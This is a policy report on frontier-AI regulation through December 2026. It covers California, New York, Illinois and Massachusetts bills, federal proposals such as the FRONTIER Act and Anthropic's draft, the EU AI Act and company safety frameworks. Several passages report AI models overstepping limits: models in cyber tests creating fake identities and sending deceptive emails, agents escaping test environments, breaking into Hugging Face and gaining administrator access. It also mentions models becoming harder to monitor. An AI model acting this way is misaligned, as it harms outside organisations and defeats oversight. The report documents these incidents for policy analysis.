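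It also doesn't want state laws to accumulate indefinitely. In June it urged Congress not to block state laws without a rigorous federal law, and by October it was offering lawmakers a draft that would override some of them.

The table shows the companies' own positions, except where it names a group they back. A dash means the company's own position is unclear or undocumented.

| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Andreessen Horowitz |
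|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Support if amended (July 2024); benefits probably exceed costs (August 2024) | Opposed (August 2024) | Opposed (2024) | Opposed (2024) | Opposed (2024) |
| California SB 53 | Endorsed (September 2025) | Asked for other rules to count as compliance (August 2025); asked for stronger law (August 2026) | – | Called it a positive step after signing (2025) | Mixed, after signing (2025) |
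| New York RAISE Act | Worried about breadth (June 2025); welcomed (December 2025) | Welcomed (December 2025) | – | – | Partner attacked it (June 2025) |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Opposed (April 2026) | Supported (April 2026) | – | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | Endorsed (by May 2026) | Endorsed (May 2026) | – | – | Group it backs opposed (May 2026) |
| Massachusetts Senate text | Supported (by August 2026) | Supported audits, opposed 120-day evaluations (August 2026) | Opposed (by September 2026) | – | – |

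## Federal proposals: testing, power to block a model and state preemption

Anthropic and OpenAI want different things from the states, but both would like Congress to eventually set the main rules for frontier models. As of December 2026, Congress had not done so. The federal government relies on voluntary reviews, and in June 2026 it used export controls, a power meant for sensitive goods and technology, to force a model off the market. Any federal law would probably override some of the state laws that the companies have just finished negotiating.

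### Voluntary reviews and the White House accord

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, told officials to set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using benchmarks that can stay secret.

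Officials presented the resulting framework to companies at the White House on 4 August but did not publish it, so outsiders know it only through people who attended or heard about the briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but clearly defines neither term. A developer can hand over such a model for up to 30 days before launch, preferably in nearly finished form. Officials from several parts of the administration would then examine it in a high-security environment that logs everyone who uses it.

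During the review, "employees" would have limited access to the model. Nolan takes the word to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a review would hinder research at a company that uses its unreleased models for that purpose, but it would also restrain internal use, which many proposals for AI rules have neglected. The word could also refer to government employees, since the sources mentioned it alongside the rules on storage and logging.

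The framework excludes open-weight models and adds that nothing in it restricts them once they are public. This seems backwards, because a review could change what people download only if it happened before release. Officials can still learn about these models after release, since they need nobody's permission to test published weights, and CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers. But they lose the chance to find problems before the public has the model.

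*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework. A voluntary scheme would still not cover Moonshot and DeepSeek unless they chose to join, so the change would mainly affect American developers such as Nvidia and Meta. Mitchell notes that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had met Trump and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries the week before, but does not report that Huang asked for the exemption.

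The large companies at the meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, accepted the arrangement. Smaller and open-weight developers were less happy. Nolan reports that some people saw an advantage in the exclusion, since companies trying to catch up would face fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. That fear is reasonable, because a hospital's purchasing department might well treat a federal review as a general seal of quality, even if the reviewers had looked only at hacking and weapons.

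The secrecy drew criticism from people who usually disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable federal rules, objected that rules don't work if only the companies have read them. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the scheme a de facto licensing regime. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works. Publishing a hacking test could help a developer train its model to pass, a risk that doesn't apply to publishing the rules on deadlines and early access.

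Reviewers will also need to contain the models they test. Nolan reports that in August the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its July cyber tests. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off key safeguards.

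On 29 September, companies made broader promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI). Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

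The accord brings in outside auditors a year before Illinois will require them, and it includes Meta and Nvidia, which both publish model weights. But the commitments are voluntary, so a company that abandons them can't be fined for it, though it risks embarrassment.

### The action against Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews, the Commerce Department prohibited Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5. The department was worried about the model's cyber capabilities and acted over a vulnerability whose seriousness was disputed. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, explains that in practice this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone. A service open to the public can't readily check each user's nationality.

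The withdrawal of the product line was temporary, and the public could use a Fable model again by 9 November, when Anthropic announced the general release of Fable 5.2. But the August framework did not define "national security risk", so developers still could not tell what might lead to another such order. Theresa Payton, a chief information officer in the Bush administration, told Mitchell that nobody really understood what would put a model "in the penalty box".

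Bullock, who works at the legal research group LawAI, objects that the government was unprepared and used powers of doubtful legality, without due process for Anthropic. He doesn't claim that it was wrong about the danger. He wants Congress to replace such improvisation with a proper procedure and a capable regulator. A company that has just lost its best product might instead conclude that officials should have less power over models. People with either view could ask for a federal law, but they would want very different bills.

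### What companies asked Congress for

Two days before the action against Fable, Anthropic had asked for governments to have the power to block dangerous deployments, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. It also wanted mandatory independent tests of the most powerful models. Anthropic argued that Congress should not override state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

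After the shutdown, Anthropic said that any decision to block a model should follow a fair and transparent evaluation. This was consistent with its earlier request for a power to block models, because officials had improvised a different power from the one it requested. But Anthropic now had a stronger reason to care who held the power, because it was already in court against the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it as a supply-chain risk.

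OpenAI has been less specific about blocking models. On 9 September, Chris Lehane urged Congress to act before it adjourned, with "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection" (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). He called several of the proposals then circulating serious. This position would let OpenAI support almost any bill that looked likely to pass, but it gives little idea of when the company thinks officials should be able to stop a release.

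The companies also lean towards different testers. Anthropic's proposal relies on independent organisations, while OpenAI argued in July for leaving highly technical reviews to federal experts, though a law could use both. A federal laboratory can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of real weapons programmes, which a private evaluator may never see. Private evaluators could probably expand faster than a government office, but they would depend on fees from the companies they judge.

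Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz have been clearer about what they want Congress to avoid. All four signed the July letter, which opposes "premature restrictions" and contains no request for mandatory tests. Meta and Nvidia have since gone further than the letter by voluntarily accepting outside auditors under the White House accord.

Much of the clearest evidence about the industry's views on state laws is older. In 2025, TechNet asked for a moratorium on state frontier AI laws until national standards existed, but its request is weak evidence of what each member wanted. Obsolete found that Anthropic and Microsoft did not mention preemption in their own submissions that year, and that Amazon complained about a patchwork of state laws without explicitly asking Congress to override them. A federal ban on state rules about development would address Andreessen Horowitz's complaint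 that California's SB 53 regulated how companies develop models.

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, has proposed a safe harbour for open weights. A safe harbour generally protects a company from legal liability if it meets certain conditions. This suits open-weight developers, since they can test a model before release but can't control what others do with it afterwards. Its value to the public would depend on the conditions. If a developer only had to publish a safety plan, the protection would resemble the liability shield that OpenAI supported in Illinois. It would be much more demanding to make the developer retrain the model as an attacker would, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

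### How much state law Congress should override

Congress rejected preemption twice in 2025. In July, 99 senators voted to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*. Bullock notes that the moratorium would have replaced those laws with essentially nothing. Supporters then tried to add a block on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, but party leaders removed it, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

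Obernolte and Trahan offered more in return for preemption. Their June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, combined audits and transparency duties with a three-year block on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have barred states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, but it exempted generally applicable laws and rules on what happens after deployment.

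Some commentators thought this covered only frontier safety laws like those in California, New York and Illinois, but Bullock expected courts to look at what a law does in practice, however the state had worded it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down California restrictions on selling certain pork because they effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which Congress had barred states from doing. By the same reasoning, a state rule on how chatbots talk to children might count as a rule on development if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Parts of Texas and Colorado law would almost certainly have been preempted too.

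Bullock worried even more that preemption would block laws states had not yet written. He called the June draft the best federal framework so far but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it might freeze the 2026 rules while models became more dangerous. He would have accepted a one-for-one exchange in which Congress took over transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and states lost only their laws on those subjects.

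The FRONTIER Act, which replaced the June draft, comes close to that exchange. In a statement republished by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on auditing AI companies, welcomed the bill's narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions. Purser had criticised the June draft, so the changes evidently gained the sponsors some support. But some conservatives dislike preemption in any form. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter" during the debate over the earlier draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

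Even if Congress replaced each preempted state rule with an equivalent federal one, preemption would stop states from improving their laws, which they have been doing quickly. Illinois required audits less than a year after California had dropped them, and within weeks the Massachusetts Senate voted for evaluations every 120 days. Congress would need to update the federal rules as quickly or let a regulator do so.

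### Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic confirmed the draft was its own and said the bill set out proposals it had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

The 37-page draft bill is marked as last edited on 29 September. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an empty findings section and blanks or brackets in place of some penalties and time limits. Anthropic might have filled some gaps later, but its plan for blocking models was already detailed.

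| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Who evaluates the biggest developers? | IVOs with a government licence | Evaluators that register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| How often? | At least every six months | Every 180 days |
| Can Commerce set standards for evaluators? | Yes | No |
| Who can halt a model? | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review afterwards | A federal court in Washington, if Commerce petitions it |
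| What must the government show? | An imminent catastrophic risk, at first on a preliminary determination | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from listed causes |
| How long is the first suspension? | Up to 45 days | 45 days |
| Which state duties would it displace? | Catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
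| Could a state still halt a model over catastrophic risk? | No express ban | No |

The lower compute threshold in Anthropic's draft makes a large difference for open-weight models. Kimi K3, at the rough estimate of 2.5 × 10^25 operations, would be a frontier model under Anthropic's draft but not under the FRONTIER Act. Muse Spark Open would be close to the threshold. But Anthropic's draft also has a $500 million revenue test for its upper tier, so a developer that earned little from a free model would probably avoid the heaviest duties.

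Anthropic's draft does not include the FRONTIER Act's licensing or any professional standards for evaluators. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, quotes Bullock's prediction that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. For example, a developer could choose an evaluator who plans a week of interviews over one who plans three months of biology tests, even though neither fee depends on the result. Bullock had already made a similar argument about the Illinois audits, but he blamed the state's limited capacity rather than its law, and Anthropic was writing for the federal government, which has the capacity.

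Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. The draft would also displace state laws, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Purser argued that if Congress preempts state safety laws, it should at least create federal rules that can change over time. Hashim added that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI may be able to improve itself without human help as early as next year. This seems to be the critics' best point, because the draft would leave most of the updating to Congress, and Anthropic expects the technology to change faster than Congress usually legislates.

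Fixed rules have the advantage that a hostile official can't rewrite them, and Bullock concedes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. But they also prevent officials from tightening the requirements for weak evaluators, which is a serious drawback. Congress could reduce the danger from a hostile official by setting a minimum standard that regulations may only raise.

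The draft is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts bill. After praising that bill, the company proposed a federal law that would override it, require less frequent evaluations and set no official standards for evaluators. The company may have thought Congress would not accept stricter rules, but the FRONTIER Act, which had stronger auditing requirements, already had bipartisan sponsors.

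If an evaluator found that a model posed an imminent risk of a catastrophic cyberattack, both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would require it to tell Commerce within 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend the model the day Commerce was told, if the danger was too imminent for notice. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to prepare its own case, file a petition and persuade a judge to stop the model.

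A court might still act within days. If a closed model is dangerous, a week's delay prolongs the danger by a week, and then the developer can switch the model off. But if the developer publishes a model's weights during that week, thousands of people could download them before the order arrives. Anthropic has argued that open weights may add risk because nobody can withdraw them, yet the slower procedure in its draft would work worst for open-weight models.

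Under Anthropic's approach, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. A judge who may know nothing about virology would therefore have to decide afresh whether a model can help someone make a virus. Courts often give some weight to an agency's expert judgement, and the FRONTIER Act would let them overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

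The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the text does not also require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge would be unlikely to overlook that harm, because Commerce must prove an imminent danger to get an order. Still, it is strange for the text to list only the harm from an order when Commerce has already shown that more than 50 people may soon die.

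Anthropic's approach makes more sense as a response to what happened in June. A judge is independent of the White House, and the draft bars every other federal agency or official from suspending a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Had it been law, the Commerce Department would probably have had to prove its case against Fable in court. The FRONTIER Act also puts federal action on imminent catastrophic risk through a single process, but Commerce controls it. Officials might also get around the act by citing a different reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology.

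Under the draft, state legislatures and courts would also lose any power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk, a restriction that Hashim does not find in the FRONTIER Act. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a frontier model. That is a serious criticism of a company that had asked in June for governments to be able to block dangerous deployments. But its force depends on how strong existing state powers are, and nobody has tested those powers against a frontier release.

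Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. These provisions matter more since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests outweighed its safety concerns, and that a capricious administration had made the company self-protective. Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it worries about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. The events of June make this plausible, but they also gave Anthropic a legitimate complaint, so the motive alone doesn't discredit the idea of involving a court.

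Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, responded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. On some other complaints, he suggested only that future proposals would address them.

### The Senate talks

While Anthropic was circulating its draft, Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, were negotiating a different bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. In early September, Gold's sources thought it was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. AI companies and advocacy groups had already commented on the unpublished text.

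According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the bill would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers have taken reasonable steps. This duty is closer to California's vetoed SB 1047 than to any existing state law, because a developer could breach it through carelessness even if it followed its own published framework.

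For an open-weight developer, reasonable steps might have to include protecting the model against cheap retraining by others, the problem that made SB 1047 so unpopular with Meta. The senators had not published wording that would settle whether such protection was required.

Under the Senate plan, the government could also block some unsafe models, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. Anthropic's draft would require the government to go to court first. The Senate plan would keep a dangerous model off the market during the court challenge, but it would also keep out a safe model that officials had misjudged.

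The senators had not agreed on who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, which is closer to OpenAI's July position than to Anthropic's, which relies on private evaluators. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) was reporting disputes by 11 September over how far the bill should go.

Trump was another obstacle. On 14 September, Thune said guardrails for frontier models made sense, while Trump saw no need for Congress to act, according to Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*. Kight (2026) reported in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* that nine days later Thune told Axios Trump was "not really dug in" against them. But the talks had stalled by the end of the month, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety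 talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

Progressives wanted to go further. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a new federal agency and certification of new models. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic risks in early October, and on the same day a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue developers.

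Around 23 October, a week after the leak, Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* summarized reporting by the Washington outlet Punchbowl that the senators had been close to proposing their bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic reportedly wanted the law to require public disclosures about the risks of its systems and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power. That power would presumably let the department keep seeking orders to stop a company's conduct.

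The account rests on unnamed sources, but it fits the leaked draft, in which Anthropic accepted disclosure duties and tried to limit the government's power to intervene. On disclosure, the company was asking for more regulation than the senators had offered. Anthropic can't be the only reason there is no bill, because the talks had already stalled in September over disagreements about the bill's scope.

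### Federal law in December 2026

Congress has not enacted any of these proposals. If the FRONTIER Act lapses in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. In early November Trump softened a little, saying that some guardrails would be acceptable if they did not leave the United States far behind China. But Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

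The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January, the day after the accord's deadline for hiring auditors. The largest American developers will then have binding transparency duties in three states, and they have voluntarily promised the White House that they will accept outside audits. If one of them is about to release a dangerous model, federal officials can ask it to wait, or they can try export controls again.

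## What companies did once the rules applied

As of December 2026, two of these laws have applied long enough to show how companies behave under them. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and California's SB 53 in January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws start on 1 January 2027. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all published safety frameworks. The most serious complaints concern OpenAI, which signed the EU's code of practice and lists SB 53 among the laws it has supported. No authority has announced a fine under the EU or California law.

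### Who signed the EU code

The code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but developers that sign it can prove they obey the AI Act by showing that they follow the code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, other developers have to convince the Commission in some other way, with more paperwork and less legal certainty. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk.

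On 1 August 2025, Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral. Meta had already refused, which did not exempt it from the AI Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

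Elon Musk's xAI signed the chapter on safety, which covers the gravest dangers, but not those on transparency and copyright, which cover documentation and training data. The company said it supports AI safety, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, and Outlook Business reported that it considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful. This suggests that xAI's main objection was not to safety regulation.

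The list has since shrunk, and in September 2026 it had 21 full signatories, plus xAI for its one chapter. Accexible, a small firm on the European Commission's list in April, was gone by then, but all the large companies Kroet named remained. Meta, Nvidia, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were not on the list. Mistral and IBM publish model weights and signed all three chapters, so releasing weights doesn't by itself explain a refusal to sign.

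### Requests to delay the AI Act

In July 2025, the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause key parts of the act for two years, including the rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule that August. Mistral signed the code within weeks of asking for the delay.

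An amending law called the AI Omnibus later postponed the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Industry pressure may have contributed, but governments weren't ready either. Gao notes that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for market surveillance.

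Frontier developers gained little from any of this. Their only grace period was the year the original act had already set between the date their duties began and the date the Commission could enforce them.

### How the Commission has used its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines, but it has mostly asked for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September, which is probably when the Commission publicly confirmed them. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes the Commission's approach before the requests as very cooperative.

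More than 30 companies received the Commission's first letters under the AI Act. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes one set of questions about the safety of the most advanced models and another about copyright and transparency. The second set was aimed especially at companies that had skipped voluntary talks with the Commission's AI Office or had not published a summary of their training data. The code had only 22 signatories, counting xAI, so at least nine of the recipients had not signed it.

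The summer's security incidents led the Commission to speak more sharply. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By mid-October, the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and to Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It had judged the documents volunteered by the two companies to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

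Legal experts disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. Its duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, but at least one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. The timing also complicates the question, because when OpenAI identified its models as responsible on 21 July, it already had a duty to report serious incidents but the Commission couldn't yet enforce that duty. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

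In November the Commission was still asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the two companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament ask the Commission to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Such checks would matter for a model like Kimi K3, because outsiders can estimate that its training compute exceeded the EU's threshold, but only Moonshot knows the real figure.

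### Frameworks and reports in California

SB 53 has led companies to write separate compliance documents. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before the law took effect, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, according to the website TensorFeed. OpenAI did much the same in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes itself as both the company's SB 53 framework and the public summary that the EU code requires. It accompanies the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own policy on severe risks. The new document came more than four months after the law took effect, but OpenAI had the older policy in the meantime, so the date alone doesn't show a breach.

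Companies have a reason to split their commitments between two documents. SB 53 makes only the framework enforceable, so a cautious lawyer would limit it to promises the company can easily keep and leave the ambitious ones in a policy the company can revise freely. The enforceable commitments may therefore be the weaker ones.

Meta replaced the early 2025 version of its AI framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, the day before Muse Spark's launch. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological risk, cyber risk and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down a system. Its companion, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, compares a version of the model with its rivals. That version scored 51.9 on a test of virology troubleshooting, against 49.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 46.9 for Google's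 Gemini 3.1 Pro. On questions about laboratory protocols, it scored 93.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 77.5.

The law requires only summaries of risk assessments. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that lawmakers dropped SB 1047's requirement to disclose testing details, so Meta's tables of scores probably go further than the law requires. The scores help rank models, but they don't show how much a beginner could achieve in a laboratory using one.

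Companies can also redact what they publish. Meta says it will remove trade secrets and anything else the law lets it withhold, and will explain its redactions when it safely can. It does not publish the detailed steps in its attack scenarios. Withholding them is sensible when the scenario involves a bioweapon, but outsiders then can't judge whether Meta tested the right things.

### The alleged breaches of SB 53

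In September, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI's framework sets out up to three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the company released GPT-5.6 and then GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of the four.

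OpenAI had instead assessed both models under its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. The company said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. The Midas Project replies that the framework does not assess loss of control, the danger that the summer's incidents had made most prominent.

The loss-of-control allegation is the hardest of these for OpenAI to answer, because of the wording of its framework. OpenAI commits there to estimating risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", which gives it a defence for the missing labels, and it describes its method for manipulation as still at an early stage. But it also says that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it documents the results in the reports the law requires. A summary of that estimate for Astra should therefore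 be public, unless OpenAI never made one, in which case it seems to have broken its framework.

Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so the Midas Project can do no more than publicise its analysis. The state had not announced a penalty by early December.

### Incidents and California's lawsuit

Nobody outside government can yet tell how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53. The reports are confidential, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

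The law may also not require developers to report the best-known incident, the Hugging Face break-in. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in injured nobody. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the model's behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not come from a test designed to provoke it. In August, OpenAI asked for a rule requiring developers to notify organisations whose security their models bypass, which would fill part of this gap.

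The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has obtained more through an investigation. His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that in one case agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

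Bonta alleges that, weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had left the test environment. He also says the company obstructed the investigation and answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had engaged constructively and that the suit singled it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The spokesperson addressed the subpoenas less directly. Both accounts of the incidents could be true, since Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations.

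The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The older laws suit Bonta better because they let a court order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines. He could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, since breaking another law can count as unfair competition. OpenAI's framework might then become important, because its listed protections against insiders include "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", which means that models run in isolation with limited outgoing connections. OpenAI could answer that it kept its promise to use a safeguard even if the safeguard failed.

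California's first big case against a frontier developer may therefore rely mostly on laws that long predate SB 53. That transparency law has still given Bonta a set of public promises to compare with the company's conduct.

### What open-weight developers have filed

Few open-weight models clearly fall under SB 53. The rough estimates given earlier put training at about 10^25 operations for Muse Spark Open and 2.5 × 10^25 for Kimi K3, well below California's threshold of 10^26. Both models are near or above the EU's threshold, so the AI Act is the law most likely to apply to them.

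Mistral's main public commitment is its signature on the code. METR's comparison of twelve developers' safety policies doesn't include Mistral or any Chinese company. Signing the safety chapter requires Mistral to write such a policy only if it has a model with systemic risk. Nvidia has published a risk assessment policy but hasn't signed the code. Z.ai's risk framework with Concordia AI is the most detailed Chinese document on what happens after weights are public, but Z.ai published it voluntarily, 15 months after the EU's duties began.

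Publishing weights can also exempt a developer from some documentation requirements in Europe, as Constantin pointed out when Meta was still deciding whether to publish Muse Spark's. But the revenue clause in Muse Spark Open's licence probably disqualifies the model from that exemption. Meta published the weights anyway, which suggests that avoiding documentation was not its main reason.

Meta said that Muse Spark Open had received extra safety training and met the thresholds in the company's risk framework (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). The claim about the thresholds matters much more, because users can undo the training.

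### OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks compared

OpenAI and Meta each have both open-weight and closed models. But OpenAI wrote its framework mainly for models it runs itself, while Meta's has separate provisions for models whose weights it publishes.

| Question | OpenAI, May 2026 | Meta, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When does biology become a serious concern? | The model gives novices meaningful help with a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | The model substantially helps small groups of low or moderate skill with complex work, or skilled groups with high-impact agents |
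| When does cyber? | It automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits important flaws | It makes serious attacks much cheaper or faster, finds flaws that would take experts a month, or greatly scales up scams |
| Are there numerical thresholds? | None for these risks | Yes, for simple hacking tasks and for refusals in biology |
| How does the company test a model before publishing weights? | Takes the release strategy into account, with no separate procedure | Retrains the model in dangerous skills to estimate the most it could do |
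| Which safeguards does it describe? | Mainly monitoring, automated detection and investigations after launch | Refusals, filters and monitoring, which must withstand the attackers that each type of release allows |
| What if the risk is too high? | No deployment until safeguards reduce it | The same |

Under Meta's framework, a model passes the first stage of cyber testing if it scores below 75% in every category of simple hacking challenge. The score is the chance of solving a challenge at least once in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 13% of them has a 75% chance (1 − 0.87^10) of at least one success in ten, so a model can fail most of its attempts and still trigger further testing.

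One example of high risk in Meta's framework is a model that breaks through a realistic company network at least once in ten attempts without setting off any alarms. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten British and American test runs, but that would not settle its rating under the framework, because the test network had no defenders or security software.

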